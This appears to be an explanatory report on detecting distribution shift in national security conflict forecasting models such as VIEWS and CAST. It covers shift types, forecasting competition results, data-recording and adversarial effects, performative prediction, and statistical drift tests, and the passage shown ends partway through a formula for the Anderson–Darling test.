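# Detecting when national security forecasting models no longer fit current conditions

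## Security forecasting models and the ways their data can change

Security forecasting models are computer programs that estimate how likely war, unrest or the fall of a government is in a given place and period, or how many people such an event will kill. Most of them learn from years of past data on violence, economies and political institutions. They find the combinations of conditions that tended to come before violence, then check which countries show those combinations now. Foreign ministries, UN agencies and aid organisations use the results to help decide where money, staff and attention should go.

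All of this depends on new data resembling old data. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives is a *distribution shift* ("distribution" here means how often each value, or combination of values, occurs). A model that has become outdated in this way still produces a number every month in the usual format, so the failure is easy to miss. According to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the manual for a software toolkit that tests image data, anyone who fields a system for many years should plan for such shift from the start. Many of the methods for detecting shift come from outside conflict research, and how well they work for security models depends on those models' inputs and outputs.

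### What three forecasting systems take in and put out

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), led by PRIO research professor Håvard Hegre. The team has published monthly forecasts for Africa since July 2018, according to its *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022). Uppsala University says the system now covers every country, with a finer grid for Africa and the Middle East. PRIO's *VIEWS* gives the size of the grid squares as 55 by 55 kilometres.

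Each monthly release contains two kinds of forecast for 1 to 36 months ahead, both defined in VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. One is the expected number of battle-related deaths. The other is the probability of at least 25 battle-related deaths in a country-month (one country in one month, the usual unit in this field), or of at least one in a grid square. According to PRIO (2025), the inputs include past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions. The current version, fatalities003, went into use in November 2025, according to VIEWS's *Model Directory*.

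VIEWS forecasts only state-based conflict, meaning fighting over government or territory in which at least one side is a state. For Sudan, PRIO reported a forecast of 4,300 deaths from such conflict in 2026, compared with about 7,200 in 2025 up to the time of the forecast. Yet the siege and massacres at El-Fasher, in Darfur, killed some 60,000 people in 2025, according to an estimate in Geo.tv's *World conflicts hit peak in 2025* (2026). Such deaths count mainly as attacks on civilians, which the VIEWS models of 2018 to 2021 covered and the later ones do not, so no test on VIEWS's own outcome variable would register them.

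The timing of retraining also matters. VIEWS retrains once a year, when the Uppsala Conflict Data Program releases its final figures for the previous year. The models in the August 2023 release were trained on data from January 1990 to December 2017 and calibrated (adjusted against known outcomes) on data from the four years to December 2021. Data from January 2022 onward served only as input to the forecasts, so the models had not been trained or calibrated on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The forecasts in that release ran to August 2026, more than four and a half years after the last outcome used to train or calibrate the models.

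VIEWS also faces a small distribution shift in ordinary operation, because it is trained on final yearly data but uses provisional monthly data for the most recent months, whose final figures are not yet available. The final data include an event only if fighting between the two opponents caused at least 25 battle deaths in that calendar year, while the provisional data have no such threshold.

CAST, the Conflict Alert System, is produced by ACLED, a non-profit that pays some 150 researchers around the world to log political violence. CAST forecasts numbers of events, whereas VIEWS forecasts deaths. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system separately predicts the numbers of battles, explosions or other remote attacks, and attacks on civilians in each province, each country and the world as a whole. The forecasts cover six consecutive four-week periods, and ACLED updates them every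 week. Most inputs come from ACLED's own data on recent violence, violence in neighboring areas, the types of armed group that have been active, and peace agreements in the past six months. The model also uses population, infant mortality and measures of political institutions, which change more slowly.

The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, with a fitting rule suited to counts that are mostly zero. A further step adjusts the forecasts so that provincial figures add up to national totals and national totals add up to the global total. ACLED also gives a high and a low figure for each forecast, based on the model's past errors. Weekly updates keep CAST more current than a model updated yearly, but its data go back only to January 2018 and so contain few examples of rare events.

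Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), from the American think-tank RAND, is harder to pin down. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* describes an AI forecasting system, completed in February 2026, which put the chance that Iran's regime would collapse or give way to another by the end of the year at 20%. RAND itself describes ISF as a "hybrid methodology" that joins probability forecasts to foresight techniques such as scenario development. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, lay out the method in five steps:

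1. A team agrees with the policymakers on the topic, the timeline and the scope.
2. It writes scenarios, breaks them down into drivers and observable signals, and turns the signals into questions with a definite answer by a definite date.
3. It arranges the questions on a map, by driver and by priority.
4. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions, and the team feeds these back into the scenarios, which it reopens when an answer comes as a surprise.
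5. The team briefs the policymakers and starts again.

In RAND's illustration, the strategic question is whether Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027, and one subquestion is how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. People make the forecasts in that version. The Iran figure was produced with no human vetting of inputs or outputs, which suggests that the AI version automates much of the work, though it still draws partly on the pooled opinions of non-experts, according to Fortune's *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026). RAND's own crowd platform, with 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions, has since closed. Unlike VIEWS and CAST, ISF has no published table of training cases to compare with this month's data, and most drift tests need one.

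### Documented use and vendors' claims

The Economist names the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service as users of VIEWS, and UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry as users of CAST. Corrado Scognamillo of UNDP's crisis-risk unit tells The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only where violence is already under way. He considers every model unreliable for predicting the onset of a new conflict. RAND lists the US government, the intelligence community and military commands as intended customers that ISF's forecasting could help. A magazine requested the Iran forecast.

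The developers make fairly modest claims about accuracy. VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten for 2023, and PRIO adds that its forecasts tend to be conservative. Naming the deadliest countries is not a very demanding test, since large wars usually continue from one year to the next. ACLED highlights the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023, where CAST correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings, but one state in one month is little evidence of how accurate CAST is in other places or months.

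The consultancy Verisk Maplecroft released a Predictive War Index to clients in late May 2026, three months after the Iran war began. The model was trained on data from 1995 to 2022, and Verisk told Fortune that in early January it would have put the probability of war in Iran at 66%. Testing a model on years outside its training data is the right kind of test, but Verisk chose this case after the war had started, and the 66% means little without the number of other countries that scored as high in January and stayed at peace. Verisk also said that another of its models predicted six of seven government collapses since October 2023, but that count leaves out the governments that the model flagged and that survived. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) reported the launch in late October 2026 of Rift, a tool from the American firm Redpoint Advisors that rates a country's risk of conflict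 and protest, but the launch is not evidence for or against the tool's accuracy.

### Models that rank material for analysts

A prioritisation model scores each report, satellite image or place for urgency and ranks them, and analysts work down the list from the top until they run out of time. Any forecasting system becomes a prioritisation model once somebody uses its output this way. Hegre recommends VIEWS for much the same purpose, to help direct attention and resources to where the need is likely to be greatest.

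In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) argue that AI could widen intelligence services' coverage by monitoring countries that few analysts follow and prompting managers to reassign staff when something unusual appears there. They also found that people still did most strategic warning work, and that AI tools were used for particular tasks but not on a large scale. They mention two reported successes: the US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the firm Rhombus Power, which "reportedly" predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry that will take in images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras.

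When a model ranks reports for analysts to read, the errors that matter are those that change the order. If the model overstates every risk by half, the order stays the same and the analysts lose nothing. If it puts an important report near the bottom, nobody reads that report, and quite possibly nobody ever learns of the mistake. A shift in the data is therefore more dangerous when it changes the order than when it changes every score by the same proportion.

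### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Krishan Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, told Fortune that a trade blockade or a round of sanctions does not behave like an unusually large move within the normal range: it "changes the distribution entirely". There are several ways in which that can happen, and probability notation separates them. Write X for the inputs to a model (say, last month's violence and the price of bread) and Y for the outcome (fighting or no fighting). P(X, Y) is the probability of meeting a given combination of the two, and one can split it up in two ways:

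P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each set of inputs occurs, and P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, which is what a forecasting model tries to learn. P(X|Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome, such as how often a particular set of inputs came before an outbreak of fighting. The subscript t marks the training data, and d marks the data in deployment. The three standard kinds of shift are defined by which of these terms differs between the two.

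**Covariate shift** occurs when P_t(X) ≠ P_d(X) but P_t(Y|X) = P_d(Y|X). The inputs change, but their relationship to the outcome does not. DataEval gives the example of a vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. The fog doesn't change which objects are trucks, but the model was trained on very few images of trucks in these conditions. A conflict model can have the same problem. Suppose no province in CAST's training data had more than 200 battles in four weeks, and one now has 400. A decision tree splits cases at values found in training, so it sends the new province down the same branch as a province with 200. The true relationship between battles and the outcome may be stable, but the training data had no cases from which the model could learn it at this level.

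**Label shift** occurs when outcomes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, so P_t(Y) ≠ P_d(Y) while P_t(X|Y) = P_d(X|Y). Outcome frequencies do change in practice. Geo.tv, drawing on PRIO's *Conflict trends*, reported 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and said that conflicts between states had doubled in a year to eight.

The damage from pure label shift is easy to calculate. Let π_t be the share of country-months with fighting in the training data and π_d the share now, and let "odds" mean the probability of fighting divided by the probability of none. Then, for any country:

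correct odds now = model's odds × [π_d / (1 − π_d)] ÷ [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

If fighting used to occur in 1 country-month in 100 and now occurs in 2, a forecast of 20% should be about 34%. Pure label shift multiplies every country's odds by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking that a prioritisation model produces. But a ministry that acts whenever the uncorrected probability passes 30% will act too late.

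In **concept drift**, the inputs keep the same distribution but their relationship to the outcome changes: P_t(X) = P_d(X), but P_t(Y|X) ≠ P_d(Y|X). (DataEval prints the second condition with an equals sign. This is a misprint, because equality would mean nothing had changed.) Social media are a plausible security example. Many forecasters mine posts for signs of discontent, but Jack Rooney, who heads the intelligence firm Aldebaran Threat Consultants, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making posts less reliable for prediction. If paid accounts replace citizens as the source of half the angry posts, the volume of anger can stay level while its link to real protest weakens. Rooney's firm sells data from human sources, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is sound enough. The causes DataEval lists include new variants of a vehicle, changes in how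 people label data, and changes in adversaries' behaviour. Concept drift is the dangerous kind for ranking because it can change the order of individual cases.

A single event usually causes more than one kind of shift. In the same week, a blockade can push trade figures outside their historical range, make fighting more common, and change how a given trade figure relates to the risk of war. Analysts also can't tell from a count of wars which kind of shift has occurred. The number may have risen in 2025 because more countries were in dangerous conditions, or because the same conditions now lead to war more often.

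The distinction matters because the three kinds of change are not equally easy to detect. Covariate shift changes the inputs, which arrive early. Pure concept drift doesn't change the inputs, so only outcomes can reveal it. Label shift changes the inputs, but only very slightly when events are rare. If the share of country-months with fighting rises from 1% to 2%, 99 of every 100 inputs still come from the same mix as before, so a test on the inputs could easily miss that the share has doubled.

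### Whole batches and single cases

Drift detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both compare new inputs with the training data. Drift detection tests whether a batch of inputs, such as every country's data for October, could have come from the same distribution as the training data. OOD detection scores how much a single case, such as Sudan in October, differs from the training data.

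Drift tests and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores can each miss changes that the other catches. If 199 countries look normal and one is unlike anything on record, that country barely affects the batch, so a drift test will probably miss it. But if every country is well within the range of past data and three times as many as usual combine moderate violence with falling incomes, an OOD score won't flag the change because no single country is unusual. DataEval concludes from work on images that a fielded system needs both methods, and its reasoning applies equally well to country data.

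### Measuring a detector

The usefulness of an alarm depends on three quantities. The *false alarm rate* is the share of normal periods or cases that a detector wrongly flags. The *detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm. The *base rate* is how often an event occurs, whether the event is a war that a model forecasts or a shift that a detector should catch.

People tend to underestimate how many alarms will be false when real shifts are rare. Suppose a detector checks a model once a month with a false alarm rate of 5%, a common setting in statistics and the default in at least one of DataEval's tests. Suppose too that a real shift occurs once in five years and the detector has an 80% chance of catching it in the month it happens. Over those 60 months, the detector would raise on average about three false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so only about one alarm in five would be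 real. Weekly checks at the same setting would give two or three false alarms every year. An OOD detector with a 5% false alarm rate, run on 200 countries, would flag about ten of them in an ordinary month.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, because the detector needs more evidence before it raises an alarm. The right setting depends on how much harm false alarms and delays would each cause. An aid agency that plans a year ahead can wait three months for a firmer signal, but a watch officer working through overnight reports needs one much sooner.

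### Rare events, late outcomes and secret records

A drift detector has far fewer outcomes to work with in security than in fraud detection or online advertising, which would supply thousands a day. The eight conflicts between states in 2025 were the most in any year since 1946, so a model of interstate war has had at most eight cases a year worldwide. Deaths are also unevenly spread, with Ukraine accounting for more than half of those that PRIO forecast for the ten worst-hit countries in 2026. A ceasefire there could cause a forecast error that outweighs all the others. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that in some regions nobody collects the data, that past collection was unsystematic, and that one person's act can trigger unrest, as when a fruit seller set himself on fire before the Arab Spring.

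Outcome data also arrive late. The Uppsala programme extracts its provisional data on the 20th of each month (Högbladh, 2025, *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*) and releases final figures once a year. Scoring a forecast made 36 months ahead therefore takes three years plus this lag. Since concept drift shows only in outcomes, no statistical method can detect it before the outcome data are available. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Scognamillo warns that a prediction of unrest, right or wrong, may tempt a regime to crack down first, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the model was mistaken.

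Secrecy limits what researchers outside government can learn about the forecasts officials use. RAND produced its Iran figure without classified intelligence or the human vetting customary for forecasts that government agencies commission, so the public figure is not what an official would have received. Outside researchers can test drift detectors on VIEWS, CAST and the public event data behind them. To apply those results to models that use classified reporting, they must assume that secret data drift in the same ways as public data, which they cannot check.

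## Why security forecasts go out of date

A forecasting model can stop fitting current conditions because a war breaks out, the people who record violence change what they count, an opponent adapts, or somebody acts on the forecast. The public evidence on these causes is very uneven. Two open competitions have measured how well conflict models perform when violence changes, but the evidence on deception by opponents consists mostly of practitioners' remarks.

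### New wars and the pull of past conflict

Violence tends to continue where it already exists, return to countries that have had it before, and spread to neighbouring countries, so a model can forecast it fairly well from past violence alone. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network whose only inputs are the places and times of past violence. It was compared with the 2020 VIEWS model, which had many more inputs, on average precision, a measure that rises when a model ranks the places that later saw violence above those that did not. HydraNet scored higher for fighting that involves a state, fighting between non-state groups and attacks on civilians. VIEWS has since replaced its 2020 model, so the result shows how useful conflict history is for forecasting, but not that HydraNet would outperform the current VIEWS model.

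The same dependence makes these models weak at predicting when conflicts will start. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) sorts existing models by their inputs. Models that use slow-changing conditions, such as income and terrain, can identify countries at risk but not the month when fighting will start. Models that use past violence are the best at fine geographical detail, but they project old patterns forward and miss an escalation until it appears in the data. Models that use news might detect rising tension sooner, but most reduce the articles to the shares of about 15 to 25 topics and discard the rest. Croicu and von der Maase, who work at the two institutions that run VIEWS, write that it combines all three approaches and still has trouble predicting when wars begin and end.

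A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss new wars. In the Uppsala data, 87% of country-months have no deaths from state-based conflict, and in a given month 99% of grid squares have none. Suppose that 26 of 200 countries are at war and that one more joins them this month. A forecast of "same as last month" is right about 199 countries, or 99.5%, but misses the new war, which is the case that needed a warning. Testing for changed inputs does little to help, because until the first deaths, a history-based model receives the same zeros for the country about to go to war as for any country with a long peace.

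### The 2020 competition

In March 2020 the VIEWS team invited researchers to forecast changes in violence, because existing systems were better at forecasting its presence or absence. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the 17 entries from 15 teams, nine for countries and eight for grid squares, all in Africa. The teams had data up to August 2020 and until 30 September to submit forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021. Since six months contain few large changes, the teams also produced forecasts for every month from 2017 to 2019, using only data from before each forecast.

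The quantity to forecast was

change = ln(Y_t + 1) − ln(Y_{t−s} + 1)

where Y_t is the number of deaths in month t and s is the number of months ahead, from two to seven. The logarithm makes the measure proportional, so a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Adding 1 allows for months without deaths. A side effect is that a country going from no deaths to 10 gets exactly the same value as one going from 10 to 120 (ln 11 in both cases). The target therefore mixes onsets with escalations.

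The organisers supplied two benchmark models. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with more than 400 inputs at country level. The other forecast no change anywhere. The main metric was mean squared error. A second metric, TADDA, added a penalty to the absolute error when the predicted direction was wrong.

How the entries compared with the benchmarks depended on the metric. For October 2020, every country-level entry beat the random forest on squared error, but "no change" beat every country-level entry on TADDA. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the competition's entries, though not all, lost to "no change" on common metrics. The independent scoring committee distrusted TADDA because it favours forecasts close to zero, and gave its accuracy awards on squared error alone. That was reasonable, because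 TADDA is based on absolute error, which rewards a forecast of the median, and in most countries the median monthly change is zero. Squared error rewards a forecast of the mean, which a few large changes can pull well away from zero. So losing to "no change" on TADDA is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds.

The organisers averaged all the entries, giving more weight to those that had done well on 2017 to 2019. This combined forecast predicted that violence would fall in Ethiopia and the Central African Republic. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 and escalated abruptly the following February. In the Central African Republic, deaths rose in December in a dispute over a former president's candidacy. Most country-level entries also missed the Islamic State violence that crossed from Mozambique into Tanzania in October. The combined forecast correctly predicted the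 direction of change in Mozambique, where there was plenty of recent conflict to learn from.

According to Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, the competition entries that relied most on conflict history did best where fighting was already under way. Those that added news topics or Wikipedia page views were better equipped to predict outbreaks. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, conclude that a usable signal exists some months ahead, but there is probably a limit to how well any model can do.

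One entrant, Malone, offered a theoretical reason for such a ceiling. War harms both sides, so if they could foresee it and its result, they would have good reason to settle beforehand. On this account, wars start because of things the two sides hide from each other or misjudge, which public data seldom contain.

If that is right, a missed onset does not prove that a model has gone out of date, because the same model might well have missed onsets in the years it was trained on. Evidence of drift would have to show that the model misses more of them than it used to, which takes a long time to establish with so few onsets a year. The scoring committee still thought real drift was likely, because the drivers of instability probably change over time, and it suggested revising models continually.

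### The 2023/24 competition

In the second competition, thirteen teams forecast the number of deaths in state-based conflict as a probability distribution. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and data up to the previous October to forecast each year from 2018 to 2023. The forecasts covered countries worldwide and grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. PRIO (2024) put them all on a public dashboard, with monthly scoring due to start in August 2024, so that nobody could revise a forecast once the outcome was known.

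The main metric was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to x deaths or fewer, y is the number of people who died, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast puts all its probability on zero, its score is the number of deaths.

A forecast that gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths scores 0.1² × 100 = 1 if no one dies and 0.9² × 100 = 81 if 100 people die. A forecast that is certain of no deaths scores 0 and 100. The first forecast is one point worse if no one dies and 19 points better if 100 people die, so it scores better on average whenever the true chance of 100 deaths is above 5%. This metric can therefore reward a model for flagging a small risk, which TADDA did not. One secondary metric scored the probability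 that a forecast gave to the correct range of deaths, and another scored the width and reliability of its 90% interval.

Hegre and colleagues also scored four simple benchmarks at country level. None uses political or economic data. The first forecasts no deaths anywhere. The second repeats the latest month's figure with a little random variation. The third, called Conflictology, treats a country's past 12 monthly figures as 12 equally likely outcomes. The fourth draws figures at random from all countries over the past 20 years. Their CRPS values were as follows.

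| Year | No deaths | Latest month | Conflictology | Worldwide record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.13 | 20.17 | 14.48 | 23.58 |
| 2019 | 23.02 | 9.48 | 9.15 | 22.46 |
| 2020 | 32.04 | 23.70 | 21.34 | 31.42 |
| 2021 | 87.34 | 85.61 | 76.85 | 86.63 |
| 2022 | 120.97 | 131.02 | 124.00 | 120.25 |
| 2023 | 53.54 | 678.96 | 50.36 | 52.72 |
| All years | 56.84 | 158.16 | 49.36 | 56.17 |

The "no deaths" column also shows the average monthly death toll per country, which rose fivefold between 2019 and 2022. Over the same years, recent history became much less useful for forecasting. Conflictology's error was 60% lower than that of the "no deaths" forecast in 2019, 12% lower in 2021, and slightly higher in 2022. Nine of the ten largest errors of the "no deaths" forecast were for Ethiopia or Ukraine, six of them in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

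Hegre and colleagues attribute the "latest month" benchmark's poor results from 2021 to 2023 to new wars, but the end of a war better explains its 2023 result. The average toll that year was 54 deaths per country, so an average error of 679 is possible only if the forecasts averaged more than 600. Those forecasts repeated each country's death toll from October 2022. The high average probably came from Ethiopia, where the government and the Tigrayan forces signed a peace agreement the next month.

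Conflictology had the same extreme month in its data, but its score was barely affected. It gave that month a probability of only 1 in 12, and CRPS squares the probability, so the penalty was about 1/144 of the penalty for a confident forecast. A model that assigns more uncertainty to its forecasts loses much less when conditions change, even if it has not detected the change.

In February 2025 PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid squares. At country level it was narrowly ahead of a Markov model, which treats conflict as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and a Bayesian count model. The rankings also included transformer networks and a model that used news topics. They covered at most seven of the twelve months, and Conflictology was not formally competing because the organisers had added it after the contest began.

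Events also favoured Conflictology, a benchmark that repeats the recent past. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, a period that shares eleven months with the competition. The highest totals were in Ukraine (57,166), Israel and Palestine (17,427), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537) and Sudan (10,506). All four places were at war before the entrants' data ended. Conflictology's lead is good evidence that complex models add little while existing wars go on, but Conflictology cannot foresee a new war because it only repeats the recent past.

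Some entrants acknowledged this limit. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the competition article, summarizes each entry. It describes one entry, which works much like Conflictology, as "by definition unable to predict any changes in trends", and another as unable to predict outbreaks.

### What users and developers say about onsets

Corrado Scognamillo of UNDP thinks every model is unreliable on new conflicts, which fits these results. He told The Economist that the available data often miss a crisis's true trigger. Growing inequality, for example, may matter less than a change in how people perceive it. Officials and researchers at an EU workshop in March 2025 heard that current models work best in regions that are already unstable and struggle in societies that have been peaceful (Schvitz, Corbane et al., 2025, *The Future of Conflict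 Early Warning*).

Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, says that CAST, its conflict forecasting system, works well where good data exist and that past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict. But good data would not solve the problem of predicting when conflict will break out in a peaceful country, because even a complete record of that country would contain no recent conflict on which to base a forecast.

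Hegre and colleagues accept the problem and propose forecasting a full probability distribution instead of a single number. They argue that single-number forecasts cluster around zero before a war. A forecast average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, or a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. An official can tell these situations apart only by seeing the full distribution, which is a sound reason to publish it. However, a ranking that pools new wars with old ones cannot show whether the models assign the 1% risk to the right countries.

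Croicu and von der Maase train language models on newswire text to forecast whether fighting between two armed actors will escalate. They report that these models perform better than models based on conflict history. But they tested only the 25 pairs of opponents that the news covered most, so the result concerns changes within known conflicts.

### Changes in how events are recorded

Conflict models are trained on data that people compile from news reports. As Croicu and von der Maase explain, a news agency such as Reuters or Xinhua reports an event, and a person at Uppsala or ACLED reads the report and enters a date, a place, the actors and a death toll. A change at any of these steps alters the data even if the violence stays the same.

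Suppose reporters cover 80% of the clashes in a province until the government expels most of the reporters and coverage falls to 40%. The recorded number of clashes would halve even if the actual number stayed the same. A model would then forecast less violence and rank the province as a lower risk, just as it became harder to observe by other means. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not expose the mistake, because the outcomes come from the same news reports and would fall along with the forecasts. In models that also take news topics as input, the loss of coverage can distort both the topics and the event data, since most of the reports behind the event data come from the same news agencies.

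Coding rules similarly affect a model's apparent accuracy. VIEWS's country data assigns each death to the country where it occurred, while its grid data assigns every death in a square to the country that covers most of that square. Switching a model from one dataset to the other can therefore make a battle near a border appear to move into the neighbouring country. Uppsala's final and provisional data also differ, because a yearly threshold separates them. VIEWS's forecasts count battle deaths but not attacks on civilians, which left out most of the people killed in El-Fasher.

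A forecasting model can also lose a dataset it relies on. Participants in the EU workshop acknowledged funding cuts and discontinued programmes as serious problems for the field, although Schvitz and colleagues do not name the programmes. The 2020 competition gives some idea of how much such a loss would affect forecasts. The random forest drew on at least six outside collections, including data on development, democracy and political leaders. Yet D'Orazio and Lin, who entered the competition, found that a version of their model using only conflict history beat one that also used the most useful VIEWS predictors. Another team added 20 years of machine-coded news events, which improved results on some metrics and worsened them on others.

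Losing one of these secondary datasets might therefore do little damage, at least to short-range forecasts. But a change in the conflict data themselves would affect nearly every model at once, including the benchmarks researchers use to judge the others. That is the recording change most worth watching for, and the institutions that produce the data are best placed to announce it.

### Opponents who adapt

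A government or armed group that knows which warning signs forecasters watch has a reason to manipulate them. It can suppress a sign before it acts, which lowers the model's risk estimate when a warning is most needed. Or it can produce the sign repeatedly when it plans nothing, until analysts learn to ignore it. Both tactics change the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcomes it forecasts, which is called concept drift. Unlike ordinary drift, this kind is deliberate, and an opponent can try to keep the inputs within their usual range so that statistical tests for changed inputs find nothing.

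Adaptation need not involve deception. Croicu and von der Maase point out that states and rebel groups, rather than grid squares, fight wars. Models use counts of past violence, which are late and noisy traces of those actors' decisions, such as abandoning a ceasefire. Each actor has its own strategy and tactics, but most data on the actors hardly change from year to year. When a group adopts new tactics, the change appears in a model's data only after it has altered the pattern of deaths.

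There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately misled a conflict model. The Economist reports Jack Rooney's claim that disinformation is making social media less useful for prediction, but gives no figures. Some organisations are acting as if the claim were true. The clients of Rooney's firm include defence ministries that plan to feed its human-source data into their own models. The Soufan Centre, a non-profit in New York, seeks undercover access to group chats run by organisations that advocate political violence. Private channels are probably harder to flood with false signals than public ones, but a new source covers few past wars from which a model can learn what its signals mean.

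Battle deaths are hard to fake, but they are a poor guide to new wars. News, web traffic and social media posts might reveal rising tension before the first deaths, although an opponent can influence them far more easily. A developer who adds such inputs to improve a model's chance of predicting new wars probably also makes the model easier to manipulate.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for when a forecast influences what it predicts. For example, a forecast of war may lead to mediation or to the crackdown that Scognamillo fears.

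In the usual setting, a country's risk of war is a fixed number r, and a good forecast f is one close to r. In the performative setting the risk depends on the forecast, so it becomes r(f), and a forecast is correct only if f = r(f). Sometimes no such forecast exists. Suppose a ministry sends mediators whenever a forecast reaches 30%, and that mediation cuts the risk from 40% to 20%. Then

r(f) = 20% if f ≥ 30%, and r(f) = 40% if f < 30%.

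A conflict forecast can become wrong because a ministry responds to it. Suppose a forecast of 40% leads the ministry to mediate, which lowers the risk below 40%, while a forecast of 20% leads it to do nothing, which leaves the risk above 20%. In this case, any forecast the ministry sees will be inaccurate.

Retraining can make this worse. For example, the model might forecast a 40% risk of war for a group of countries over several years, but only 20% of them go to war because the ministry mediates. The model appears to overstate the risk twofold, so the developers retrain it on the new outcomes. It now forecasts 20%, the ministry doesn't mediate, and the risk returns to 40%. In the records, the successful mediation looked exactly like concept drift. Developers can tell the two apart only if they have a record of which forecasts led to action and what was done.

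Displacement forecasts are likely to change the outcomes they predict. In April 2026 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN body, forecast that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. If aid agencies respond with food and water, fewer people need to leave and the forecast looks too high. The IOM published its map with reduced geographical detail, which The Economist links to the danger of drawing unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. This precaution is sensible, but it does not measure how forecasts change outcomes.

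For forecasts of battle deaths, the effect is probably still small. Hegre and colleagues think officials are more likely to use forecasts to soften the consequences of a war than to prevent it, and relief supplies have little effect on the number of people killed in battle. Schvitz and colleagues write that policy responses are often reactive, that there is too little money for early action, and that some officials resist algorithmic advice. The workshop also called for better documentation of cases in which a warning led to successful prevention. Without such cases, nobody can estimate r(f) for a real ministry. If governments begin to act on forecasts more often, as the developers hope, the forecasts' past error rates will become a less reliable guide to whether the models still work.

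Models that rank material for analysts can create a feedback loop. Analysts look hardest at the places a model ranks highest, so they find and record more incidents there. The next version of the model is trained on those records and ranks the same places high again. Low-ranked places produce few records, whatever is happening there. The model's measured accuracy can rise throughout, because analysts use the same ranking to choose where to look for errors. Checking a random sample of low-ranked reports would break the loop, though it would take some of the analysts' time.

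## Comparing new data with the training data

Drift detection usually relies on a *two-sample test*, a statistical comparison of two sets of data. The test needs only the inputs, so a forecaster can run it as soon as the month's data are available. However, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that many changes in the inputs raise an alarm without harming the predictions. A test of inputs also cannot reveal pure concept drift.

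### How a batch test works

The developer first chooses a reference set, usually the training data or a sample of it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) keeps this set frozen, because a reference updated with new data gradually absorbs the change the developer wants to detect. However, a frozen reference works poorly for inputs that follow a long trend. Infant mortality, for example, has fallen in most of the world, so new figures will differ from a 20-year reference and set off the alarm every month.

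The next step is to collect a batch of new data, perhaps one month of country data or one day of incoming reports. The test can detect smaller changes with a larger batch, but a larger batch takes longer to collect. The test then measures the difference between the batch and the reference data as a single number, called a distance.

The last step is to set a threshold that exceeds most chance differences, since two samples from the same distribution always differ a little. Some tests have a formula for the threshold. Others rely on permutation, which pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again, many times over. The *p-value* is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. A p-value below a chosen level, often 5%, triggers the alarm. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*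 (2025) uses 100 random splits, which is enough for a 5% level but too few to establish a p-value much below 1%.

### Testing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is the usual starting point. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test draws this curve for the new data and for the reference, and takes the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

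With n new cases and m reference cases, the alarm sounds at the 5% level when

D > 1.358 × √[(n + m) / (nm)]

According to DataEval, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than in the tails. This is a drawback for national security forecasting, because wars fall in the tail.

The Anderson–Darling test corrects for this by giving gaps in the tails more weight. If H(x) is the curve for both sets pooled and N = n + m, then

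A² = (nm/N) ∫ [F_new(x) − F_ref(x)]² / {H(x)[1 − H(x)]} dH(x)

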